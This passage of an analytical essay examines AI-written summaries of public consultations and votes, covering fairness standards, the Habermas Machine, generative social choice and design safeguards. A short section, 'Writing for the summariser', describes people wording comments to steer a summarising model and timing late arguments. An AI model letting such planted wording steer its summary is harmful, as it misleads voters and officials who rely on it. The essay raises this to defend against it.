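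One reply is that human summaries have most of these faults too. Residents can't inspect a clerk's reasoning any more than a model's, and a consultation isn't a vote. If nobody can read 10,000 responses, a decent summary at least gives each one some chance of being noticed and lets the losing side see the reasons other people gave.

Lazar and Manuali agree that a model needn't be perfect to improve on current practice, but they would hold it to a higher standard than a person. A government can hold a clerk accountable for a bad summary. Different clerks also lean in different directions, so their errors tend to cancel out. If 100 clerks with independent, random leanings each summarised a different consultation, their average lean would typically be about a tenth of one clerk's, whereas a single model summarising all 100 would have the same lean every time.

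Lazar and Manuali partly acknowledge a reply to that objection when they note that developers can intervene on a model directly. A shared bias is easier to find than 100 separate ones, and correcting it once corrects it everywhere. So whether a single model is better or worse than many clerks depends on whether anyone checks it for bias. If no one does, the objection seems stronger than the reply, because errors would spread unnoticed through every consultation.

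Lazar and Manuali argue that engaging directly with opponents can change people's preferences, and that this is valuable in itself. Their argument is about AI agents that would stand in for voters, but it applies in a weaker form to summaries. An official who reads the furious resident's own letter may come to see the closure as she does, but this is much less likely if he reads only a line about "access concerns". Residents might also stop writing letters if they think only a machine will read them.

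Lazar and Manuali conclude that governments should keep language models well away from formal decision-making, but that models could strengthen the informal debate around it. Consultations fall between the two, because a summary that helps residents follow the debate could also become part of the decision once a minister reads it. Noveck proposes standards for listening with AI, which include preserving disagreement, letting readers trace a summary back to the responses, and letting people contest how it represents them.

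### Writing for the summariser

People who know that a decision-maker reads the summary have a reason to write for the model that produces it. Some of this is harmless, since a resident who states the main point clearly and gives a source also helps human readers. Polymarket Guide's advice to add new points instead of repeating old ones would also suit a summariser that merges duplicates.

People who want to mislead can use the same knowledge. They can present one weak argument as several different ones, or write text meant to influence the model rather than human readers. Lazar and Manuali warn that when a model combines opinions into a decision, high stakes would give people an obvious incentive to steer it in such ways. In a dispute over $200,000, for example, it would be worth spending an evening on the wording of a few comments.

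Summaries can also remove clues that help readers resist influence. UMA warns voters that some commenters may be trying to influence the vote for profit, and Lambur told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion". A summary that reports an argument without the commenter's name prevents voters from applying that suspicion to someone they would have recognized in the thread.

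Summaries could also be vulnerable to late arguments. One of DL News' sources said the trick is to push an argument just as people vote, so that replies arrive too late. A summary that updates until the deadline might include such an argument before anybody has answered it, while one that stops updating earlier would miss genuine late evidence. The tactics DL News describes were aimed at human voters, so it is unclear how often anyone writes to influence the summariser.

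In public consultations, the main risk may be inequality rather than fraud. Unlike most residents, a trade association can afford to learn what kind of submission a model represents well. Organised groups have long written better submissions than individuals, but an official who reads a clumsy letter can still recognise an important point in it. If the model were worse at this than the official, organised groups would gain a larger advantage.

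### When AI models decide instead

If token holders are conflicted and summaries are unreliable, a language model could read the evidence and settle the question itself. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model matched UMA's result 89.58 per cent of the time. This figure measures agreement with UMA, not accuracy, so a model that correctly answered "No" about the mineral deal would have been marked wrong. A model with web access might also find the market odds and use them to predict the vote without working out the answer.

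In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a Polymarket rival whose own staff settle its bets. In one arrangement, the models answered separately and the majority answer was used. In the other, each model also read the other two's reasoning and could then change its answer.

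| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Separate answers, majority vote | 82.93% |
| Separate answers, weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Answers after debate | 76.11% |

Debate seems to have had almost no effect on accuracy in Kota's study, although Kota concludes that it lowered accuracy because confidently wrong models talked correct ones out of their answers. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, perhaps because they had instructions to change an answer only if they found a specific error. Given their final scores, they must already have averaged about 76 per cent before they saw each other's reasoning. Most of the accuracy gap between the two arrangements probably comes from their different first-round instructions or some other difference in set-up. The paper also calls one of the models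 GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables, which makes the comparison harder to trust.

The majority vote added little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If three models that are each right 82 per cent of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right about 91 per cent of the time, not 83. Similarly, agreement among 12 commenters is weaker evidence if they all relied on one news report.

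Their disagreements were more informative. When the three models answered separately and all agreed, they were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when they split two to one. Kota suggests sending the split questions to people. If those people received only a summary of the majority's reasoning, they would not know that the models had disagreed, which is the clearest sign that the answer might be wrong.

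## Writing and checking a fairer summary

Anyone settling a disputed question needs a fair summary of the dispute. Nobody can check a summary for fairness without first deciding how much of the text each side should get, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide it.

### Three standards of fairness

A proportional summary gives each side space in proportion to its support, while an equal summary gives every side the same space. An argument-based summary mentions each distinct reason once, however many people gave it. The table shows how each type would divide 100 words on the street closure. It counts people rather than comments and treats the six residents with mixed views as a third side.

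| | Proportional | Equal | Argument-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters (noise, children's safety) | 53 | 33 | 33 |
| Opponents (parking, deliveries, ambulances) | 29 | 33 | 50 |
| Mixed (weekends only) | 18 | 33 | 17 |
| Ambulances alone | 3 | 11 | 17 |

Supporters get the most space in the proportional summary, but opponents get the most in the argument-based one because they have three reasons and the supporters have two.

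Each standard also leaves open what to count. In a proportional summary, counting comments instead of people would raise the supporters' share from 53 words to 60. An equal summary depends on what counts as a side. If residents with mixed views don't count as one, supporters and opponents get 50 words each. An argument-based summary depends on what counts as a separate reason. Splitting children's safety into safer crossings and safer cycling would raise the supporters' share from 33 words to 43.

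Giving each opinion equal space can mislead readers badly when opinion is lopsided. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of the same length would cover everybody but suggest an even split, so Boehmer and colleagues would give the majority nine tenths of the space. American broadcasters faced a similar complaint under the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required them to present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* notes the risk of giving equal airtime to fringe positions.

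However, giving the majority nine tenths of the space is a clumsy way to show its size. If all nine people say the same thing, the summariser has to pad or repeat it, when "nine of the ten agree" takes five words. A summary can report the proportions in numbers, for residents who want to know what their neighbours think. It can then use the space for the reasons, including the one about ambulances, which residents need when deciding whether the closure is a good idea.

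### Maximum equal approval

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should approximate it. One way to do so is to ask the people on each side. Stray (2025) proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that an answer on a controversial topic should have "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side says so.

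Stray rejects two simpler standards. The first is never changing anyone's mind, which would require a model to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts favoured one side. The second is accuracy, which isn't enough because a text can mislead readers even when every statement in it is true, as Summaries A and B of the street debate both do.

Suppose the town shows three drafts to people on both sides and asks whether each draft represents them fairly.

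| Draft | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |

Draft 3 treats the two sides equally, but it is eliminated because both sides prefer Draft 2. Neither of the remaining two drafts is preferred by both sides, so Draft 2 wins because the two sides approve of it at the same rate.

Draft 1 would win a simple count of approvals. With 18 supporters and ten opponents in the thread, the percentages work out to about 20 approvals for Draft 1 and about 18 for Draft 2. Maximum equal approval still selects Draft 2 because it compares the two groups' approval rates, which in effect makes each opponent's approval count 1.8 times as much as a supporter's.

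Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the rule formally. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of a text y, and let P be the set of texts that no other text beats for one side without doing worse for the other. The chosen text is:

y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

If drafts could vary continuously, P would contain exactly one point where the two sides approve equally, under mild assumptions. In practice, a town chooses among a limited number of drafts. Suppose one draft has 90 per cent approval among supporters and 59 per cent among opponents, and another has 60 per cent among both. The rule picks the second, which lowers supporters' approval by 30 points and raises opponents' by one. Choosing the draft with the highest minimum approval gives the same result. A town in that position should probably write another draft.

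The check should also include more people. If the 28 commenters who took a side are treated as a sample of everyone who agrees with them, chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 20 points or more between the sides about a third of the time for a draft that both like equally. Reducing that gap to five points would take roughly 180 people per side.

### Testing the idea on 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues tested the principle on 20 American political issues, with questions adapted from Reddit posts. Five models answered in their default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote a case for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each participant gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The scores below measure agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly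 disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Telling GPT to write a paragraph for each side shrank its gap from 0.12 to 0.01. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, while no other answer did so on more than three. Like Draft 3, Grok's default gets nearly equal approval from both sides, but less of it. It is also even only on average, since it leans liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

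People approved of a balanced answer almost as much as one that took their side. Average approval fell by 0.06 for participants on either side. When participants rated whether the answer was fair, the drop was 2 per cent or less. But on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent. One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

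These were answers to questions, so the model could use the best arguments available to it. A summariser can only use what people wrote, and one side may have written little or argued badly. The participants also had nothing to gain from their ratings, unlike residents about to vote.

### Facts, third sides and tactical disapproval

Approval is a poor guide when part of the dispute has a factual answer. Suppose the ambulance service has measured a four-minute delay caused by the closure. A draft that reports the delay gets approval from 50 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents, while one that mentions only "concerns about access" gets 65 per cent from each group. A writer aiming for maximum equal approval would choose the vaguer draft and leave out the most important fact.

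Stray and colleagues chose to study disputes about values. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which should push approved texts towards accuracy, but they leave this to future research. Until someone tests it, it is safer to check the facts first and use approval only to choose among accurate drafts. Even then, residents can accept the four minutes and still disagree about how much they matter.

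When a question has more than two sides, the writer of a summary has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest that if a summary has room for k sides, any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the people is entitled to be represented. With 34 people and room for three sides, a group needs 12 members, so the ten opponents are not guaranteed a place. They would be guaranteed one if there were room for four sides, and the mixed residents would be if there were room for six. Guaranteeing a place for the one person who mentioned ambulances would take room for 34.

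Adding sides can also lower approval. If a draft has 80 per cent approval in two large groups and 30 per cent in a third, requiring equal approval might lead to a draft with 45 per cent approval in all three.

A side can also withhold approval to get a draft it prefers. Suppose 65 per cent of opponents actually approve of Draft 2 and 80 per cent approve of Draft 4, which is more critical, while the figures for supporters are 65 and 50 per cent. Draft 2 should win. But if many opponents pretend to dislike both drafts, and their reported approval falls to 35 and 55 per cent, Draft 4 wins because the gap between the two sides is only five points. The town could make this harder by having a random sample of residents each rate one draft without seeing the others, as in the experiment. The raters could still lie, but they wouldn't know which draft their disapproval would help.

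### The Habermas Machine

Approval can also shape the text as the model writes it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It writes a statement for a small group, usually of five people, to endorse.

Members write their opinions in private. One language model drafts 16 candidate statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce four statements, which the members rank. They then criticise the winning statement in writing, the system produces revised versions in the same way, and the members rank those. One question takes about 15 minutes.

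In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's initial statements with those of a human mediator, a fellow participant who had some training and was promised a bonus. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. But this preference doesn't seem to come from fairer treatment of minorities. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's perspective, but found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

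The evidence that critiques help is stronger. Participants chose the revised statement over the initial one about two thirds of the time. To check whether people simply liked a text they had worked on, Tessler and colleagues had 50 more groups compare revisions based on their critiques with revisions made without them. The groups preferred the revisions that used their critiques.

Critiques also gave minorities more influence. Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line from agreement to disagreement and estimated how far the minority's opinions pulled the group's statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. However, the method measures only which way a statement leans, so a revision could move towards the opponents of a street closure without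 mentioning ambulances.

The process changes opinions as well as recording them. Agreement within groups, measured as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, rose by about eight points. It didn't change in groups whose members read each other's opinions without a mediator. Majorities grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and minorities in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a bias in the model caused these shifts. However, the machine doesn't check facts, so a group can converge on a false statement.

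### Should a majority choose the statement?

The machine chooses winners by the Schulze method, under which a draft that beats every other draft head to head always wins. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a slight majority can therefore override everybody else. If a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, the insulting draft wins if a slight majority prefers it to the others. Minorities had influence on average in the experiments, but nothing guarantees that they will in a particular group.

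Chooi and colleagues would give every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group T out of n people can block a draft if all its members prefer the same set of other drafts, and that set makes up more than this share of all drafts:

1 − |T|/n

With 100 drafts on the street closure, the ten opponents could together block any draft that they all rank below the same 71 others. The person who mentioned ambulances, acting alone, could block only drafts they rank below at least 98 others, which are their two least favourite. If most drafts leave out ambulances, blocking two won't ensure that the chosen draft mentions ambulances.

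The procedure for finding an unblocked draft starts with many drafts. In each round, a randomly chosen person's least favourite is deleted, until one draft is left. Chooi and colleagues proved that the number of drafts needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it can be large. In the worst case, their formula requires almost 11,000 drafts to come within 0.1 of the full guarantee 95 per cent of the time. Their tests used only preferences simulated by ChatGPT. In those tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose drafts that a sizeable group would have blocked. Language models asked directly for common ground did well, unless they were poorly matched to the population.

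It is also unclear how much the simulated election contributes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, reports that the election was the component most responsible for statements that people endorsed. But *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found no clear gain from holding the election among more candidate statements. On one automated measure, where lower is better, the score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50. That test used a different model and no human participants, so the human evidence probably deserves more weight.

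The essay adds that predictions should be equally accurate for everyone, but they may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Misreading a resident's opinion is much like giving that resident a confusing ballot, since either can cause their view to be recorded wrongly.

Other critics question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation, and reports that critics often say people must be able to trace and contest how a text represents them. *Habermolt* (2026) instead gives people AI representatives that draft and rank statements for them, to reduce the work of reading, writing and returning. This would save time, but it could also weaken the most useful part of the process, in which people read the draft and say what is wrong with it.

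### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces a slate of k statements, each representing an equal share of the n participants, instead of one text that everybody accepts. A model searches for the statement that some group of n/k people would all rate as highly as possible. The method adds that statement to the slate, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

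With perfect predictions, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that if at least n/k people would all rate the same statement θ or higher, at least one of them gets a statement they rate θ or higher.

The proof starts with the first member of such a group whom the method sets aside. Until then the whole group was available, so the search could have chosen the group's preferred statement. The statement it chose instead must have received a rating of at least θ from everyone it was assigned to, including this member.

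For the street debate, a slate of four statements would represent groups of nine, nine, eight and eight. Supporters would probably get two statements and opponents one. The fourth would have to represent the six mixed residents and the two remaining opponents. The ambulance comment has no guaranteed place because it comes from one person, and a guarantee requires nine. The method is a precise version of the proportional standard, so it has the same main weakness.

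Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict how people would rate statements about abortion on a seven-point scale, and its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. In a pilot from August 2024, reported in a later version of the paper, they collected opinions from 100 Americans and turned the opinions into five statements. Another 100 people rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written in response to a single request.

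| | Full method | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating of assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The ratings are high partly because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, choosing the best fit that kept the groups equal. Across all ten statements, the mean rating was only 2.74. The slate worked because most people found one statement that suited them, even if they disliked the others, but its advantage over a single request is small.

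Boehmer and colleagues extended the method to slates with a word limit and to models that make mistakes, and showed how the guarantee weakens as errors grow. For example, if the model finds statements with only 80 per cent of the best possible support but makes no other errors, a group must be 1.25 times as large to be sure of representation. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that better models won't address how participants handle conflicting preferences and persuade each other. A slate drawn up before the residents hear about ambulances may not represent them afterwards.

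### Checking the finished text

A town that uses neither method can still check an ordinary summary. One check is coverage by stance, the share of people on each side whose point appears in the summary. Suppose nine supporters in the street debate write mainly about noise and nine about children. Among the opponents, six write about parking, three about deliveries and one about ambulances. All six mixed residents want a weekend closure.

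| People whose main point appears | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Opponents | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Everyone | 24 of 34 (71%) | 19 of 34 (56%) |

The overall figure makes A look better. The breakdown shows that each summary covers one side fully and the other only partly, and that both leave out the weekend proposal. Measuring coverage by stance can still miss a single omitted reason, so the check should also list the reasons.

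In a consultation with thousands of responses, someone has to find the rare reasons before writing the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests searching for unusual opinions separately among people with positive, negative and neutral views. For the tariff question, the researchers flagged about a tenth of each group, or 108 opinions in all, including one person's view that tariffs could restart conversations about race. A clerk could read 108 short comments in about an hour and decide which belong in the summary. DeliberationJudge could then score how well the summary covers each opinion, though its scores agree only moderately with people's ratings.

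A second check compares the summary's sentiment with that of its source. It should compare each side separately, because errors can cancel out. If supporters' comments average +0.5 and opponents' average −0.5, a summary in which every sentence scores zero matches the overall average even though it has removed both sides' feelings. As with the Weibo summaries, the town would also need a human-written summary for comparison.

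A third check links each claim in the summary to the comments behind it. Readers can then see whether "some opponents worry about parking" rests on six people or one, and whether those people said it. The unlinked comments show what the summary left out. If Summary A linked its three reasons to comments, ten of the 40 would be left over: three about deliveries, six about weekends and one about ambulances. A clerk could read those in a couple of minutes. The links need spot checks too, since a model can link a claim to a real comment that doesn't support it.

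### Do instructions work?

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model to be fair. Boehmer and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025 with three sets of drug reviews and a set of residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared their method, PROSE, with a single request to GPT-4o for a proportional set of opinions. One version of the request included people's comments, and the other gave only the topic. They then tried alternative statements to see how often one revealed a group large enough to deserve better representation.

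| Alternatives revealing a violation | PROSE | Request with comments | Request without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 19% | 65% | 68% |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | 14% | 36% | 41% |
| Obesity drug | 10% | 39% | 19% |
| Bowling Green | 5% | 13% | 32% |

Asking for proportionality produced many more violations than PROSE did. For the obesity drug, the model did better when it hadn't seen the reviews. However, no reviewer or resident rated the results. GPT-4o predicted their ratings, using different instructions from those in PROSE, and may have made some of the same errors as the GPT-4o summaries it was judging.

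Specific instructions about format look more promising than general appeals to fairness, although no single experiment compared the two. The balanced answers in the experiment by Stray and colleagues may have succeeded because "write one short paragraph for each side" is easy for a model to follow and for anyone to check. "Represent these 80 people proportionally" is harder to follow because the model must group the opinions, count them and divide up the words. The request to give all speakers equal attention, which failed in summaries of European Parliament debates, was similarly vague.

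None of these experiments tested whether sentiment comparisons or links to comments make summaries less biased. A town could run its own small test by summarising the same 40 comments 20 times, 10 with an instruction to include every distinct objection and 10 without, and comparing how often the two sets of summaries mention the ambulances.

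## Designing the decision so that a summary has less power

Summaries that always mention the ambulances can still anchor readers or show them which side is ahead. A town can limit these effects by changing what voters see, when they see it and who can object to it.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voters record their own view first | Anchoring | Time, and perhaps stubbornness |
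| Original comments one click away | Omissions and distorted remarks | Readers have to click |
| No tally or sentiment score until the vote closes | Conformity | Voters know less about what their neighbours want |
| Summaries from rival models or from each side | One summariser's slant | More reading, and possible false balance |
| Participants correct the draft | Omissions and misquotation | Delay, and more influence for people with spare time |
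| Published model, instructions and selection rule | Hidden or deliberate slant | Campaigners can write for the summariser |

### Recording a view before reading

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the first safeguard on trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Each scenario came with an AI recommendation, and half of these were deliberately misleading. One group of 72 answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise, while another group of 76 saw the recommendation first.

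| Final answers | Own answer first | Recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, people who answered first did about as well as a third group that had no AI. When the advice was good, answering first lowered performance by only one percentage point, but the confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points. On the observed figures, answering first is better overall if more than about 6 per cent of recommendations are misleading. If the true loss were 12 points, that threshold would be about 43 per cent.

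Asking people to record a judgment before they see a model's output could backfire, because people defend what they have written. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the output until an accountant has entered an estimate and a confidence level, but leaves open whether this prevents errors or entrenches them. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, the timing of advice made no significant difference to overall performance. In one condition, participants saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their own answer. They kept a correct answer against wrong advice 84 per cent of the time, but also kept a wrong answer against correct advice 41 per cent of the time.

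People can still be swayed after recording their own view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who had already made their own assessment still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent and as good as one's own judgement, but a slanted summary doesn't meet those conditions.

None of these experiments involved a debate or a vote. In the street debate, people who write "yes" before they learn about the ambulances are the most likely to stick to their answer stubbornly. The town could ask people for their reasons and confidence level instead of a side, which might commit them less. It would also gain comments that no summary has influenced.

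### How often people open the sources

Links to the original comments protect only the readers who follow them, and few people seem to. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When Google displayed an AI Overview, its summary at the top of the search results, people clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of visits. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview, so the true figure may be slightly higher.

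Asking people to judge a text's accuracy doesn't make them check much either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Students checked ChatGPT's references at the highest rates, hovering over about 22 per cent and clicking on about 12 per cent. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

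Residents care more about their street than about a typical search, so more of them may click the links. The links can also help people who never use them, if somebody else checks the comments and reports what they find. If each of 300 readers has a 1 per cent chance of opening the comments, the chance that at least one does is 95 per cent. With 34 readers, it is only 29 per cent. UMA's raw-comments tab could work this way too, if a voter who finds a mistake can alert the others in time. But the link for "parking" leads only to comments about parking, so the page also needs a list of the comments that the summary didn't use.

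The town could instead put some comments above the summary. Wang and colleagues suggest this for shopping sites, because summaries had less influence on people who had already read reviews. They doubt that warnings would do as much, since their participants already distrusted the summaries. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6 per cent of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent.

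Moving the summary lower on the page may weaken its effect on votes less than its effect on attitudes. In the search-page experiment by Xu and colleagues, a lower position weakened only the effect on attitudes. The town would also have to decide which comments to show first. Showing a few chosen at random would be fairer than showing the few with the most likes, but a random few would usually not include any comments about ambulances.

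### Withholding the tally until the vote closes

Hiding the running vote count takes little effort, and several proposals for online voting include it. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), on organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, recommends it wherever herding is a concern. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) describes a version for the blockchain Cardano, in which representatives commit to hidden votes and reveal them after a deadline. The representatives can still debate in public, so their statements may hint at which side is ahead.

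The evidence for these recommendations is indirect. Govers and colleagues found that displaying percentages increased conformity. However, *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) found no general move towards the majority on a Reddit forum where users judge who is in the wrong in personal disputes. Newcomers' judgements changed after the majority's verdict became public, but some went against it. Going against the majority may be easier for anonymous strangers than for neighbours.

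Hiding the vote count also leaves the discussion itself visible. In *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 198,275 votes in Wikipedia's administrator elections from 2003 to 2013, in which voters can explain their choice in writing. Later voters gave less substantial reasons, often just "per above". This trend was stronger in close elections than in landslides, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much earlier voters had written. Late voters apparently defer more because everything seems to have been said already than because they can see who is winning.

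The researchers therefore call hiding the count "a secondary option" and would prefer voters to write their reasons in isolation first. They expect a model's summary at the top of a thread to make deference worse, because it gives late voters a ready-made reason. Votes were public in all the elections, so the data can't show the effect of hiding them. Elections with more deference also did not produce measurably worse administrators.

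If the town hides the tally, it should also keep phrases such as "most residents" out of the summary. The same argument applies to an overall sentiment score, which reveals much the same information, although direct evidence on withholding sentiment is lacking. The summary should still report that one opponent is furious because her mother can't walk from the car park, so that voters know how much is at stake for her. After the vote, the town can publish the tally for anyone who wants to know what the commenters thought.

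### Using rival summaries

When readers are given two summaries, a disagreement between them can serve as a warning. The closest evidence comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered questions with help from two AI advisers. The advisers agreed in 55 per cent of 682 cases, and teams that switched to the agreed answer were usually right. When the advisers disagreed, some teams relied on their own knowledge, some relied on a model's explanation, and some chose at random. Voters with two conflicting summaries would face the same choice unless they could also check the comments.

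Agreement between models is less reassuring if they share a weakness. Suppose each of two models leaves out the ambulances half the time. Both will omit them 25 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 40 per cent of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Models from different companies tended to shift people's posts in similar directions, so a shared slant is a realistic worry.

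The town could also let supporters and opponents each approve a summary of their own case. In the search-page experiment, one-sided summaries moved attitudes by similar amounts in opposite directions, so a pair might roughly cancel out. But no participant saw both, and whichever came first might have more influence, so the town could randomise the order. The pair would still give equal space to 18 supporters and ten opponents, and the six people who want a weekend closure would have no summary.

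### Letting the room correct the summary

Participants are well placed to notice when a summary misrepresents them. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026) describes how the Dutch company Dembrane uses this in live meetings. People talk in small groups and record the conversation on their phones. The software transcribes it, identifies themes and can produce an analysis before anyone leaves, so participants can challenge and refine it. In remarks on SayIt, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador, describes a Stanford tool that similarly lets participants interrupt when they see a mistake in the live transcript or summary and correct it in a few seconds.

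Evidence on Dembrane is mostly users' impressions. In Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026), organisers who tried it report that it freed people from taking notes and that its results became more nuanced the more often they returned to it. The Habermas Machine provides better evidence that corrections help, since minority opinions gained weight after participants criticised the draft.

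How a summary is presented to the group may matter. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn against feeding transcripts to a model and presenting the result to the group as "what you said". Practitioners describe the effect as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. The co-authors, who include Dembrane's chief executive, prefer a first draft that a facilitator has reviewed and the group then revises together. People also need time to object. Swan had almost none, because a model misstated Swan's preference four seconds before the chat closed.

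Outside a meeting, corrections need rules, or the people with the most free time will rewrite the summary. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that participants can flag any clause that misrepresents them, up to three times per round. People from underrepresented groups would get a higher limit, for example:

3 + 2(1 − p)

Here p is the group's share of participants. The ten opponents of the closure would get about 4.4 challenges each, or 44 in total. The 18 supporters would get three each, or 54 in total. The limit prevents flooding but does little to offset the larger group's advantage, so someone has to judge each challenge on its merits. Wang and colleagues recommend checking challenges against the original text and making sure that nobody can use them to suppress legitimate criticism.

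This safeguard should work well for the ambulance comment, because its author has good reason to look for it, but the safeguard doesn't help people who never took part. As Consultation Guru points out, analysing what a group said more accurately doesn't make the group more representative.

### Publishing how the summary was made

If an organisation publishes its model, instructions and selection rule, outsiders can test them. Because X had published the instructions behind its "Explain this post" button, Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace most of a political difference to one guideline. This shows that publication makes a slant easier to find, but not whether voters then trust or use the summary differently.

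Even if the town publishes the instructions, a clerk can still bias the summary by generating many drafts and picking one. If each draft has a 10 per cent chance of leaving out the ambulances, a clerk who generates 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one that does. The town should commit in advance to using the first draft, or publish all of them, along with the exact comments the model received.

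Openness also helps people who want to exploit the process. If the town announces that it summarises the ten most-liked comments, campaigners will know to collect likes. A random selection is harder to exploit, especially if it picks commenters rather than comments, because posting eight times then doesn't improve anyone's chances.

Reboot Democracy combines several of these ideas in five proposed standards: a summary should be faithful to what people said, include their different views, be traceable to the evidence, be open to challenge by the people it represents, and connect clearly to decisions. For the street closure, the town could check a sample of claims against the comments, include every distinct objection, link each claim to its sources and allow two days for challenges. The council could then publish a reply to each main point. A summary could meet all five standards and still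 lead voters to follow the majority, because the standards don't cover what voters read first or whether they see a tally.

### Compared with what?

People write biased summaries too. In other remarks on SayIt, Tang says that facilitators usually write an executive summary together at the end of an assembly, and that this is "where the bias enters the most". Tang would use software to point out a single participant's view that the draft has missed, while leaving the facilitators in charge. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the Habermas Machine experiments, where raters found no significant difference in how fairly the machine's statements and those of human mediators summarised opinions.

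For a thread of 40 comments, the best option is probably for a person to read them all and use a model to check for omissions. With 2,000 responses, the realistic alternative to a model summary may be that nobody reads most of them.

Voters who get no summary may not read the discussion either. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a search result in only 15 per cent of visits to search pages without an AI Overview, and in 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. The difference remained after adjusting for features of the search, so summaries may well discourage reading, although the data are observational.

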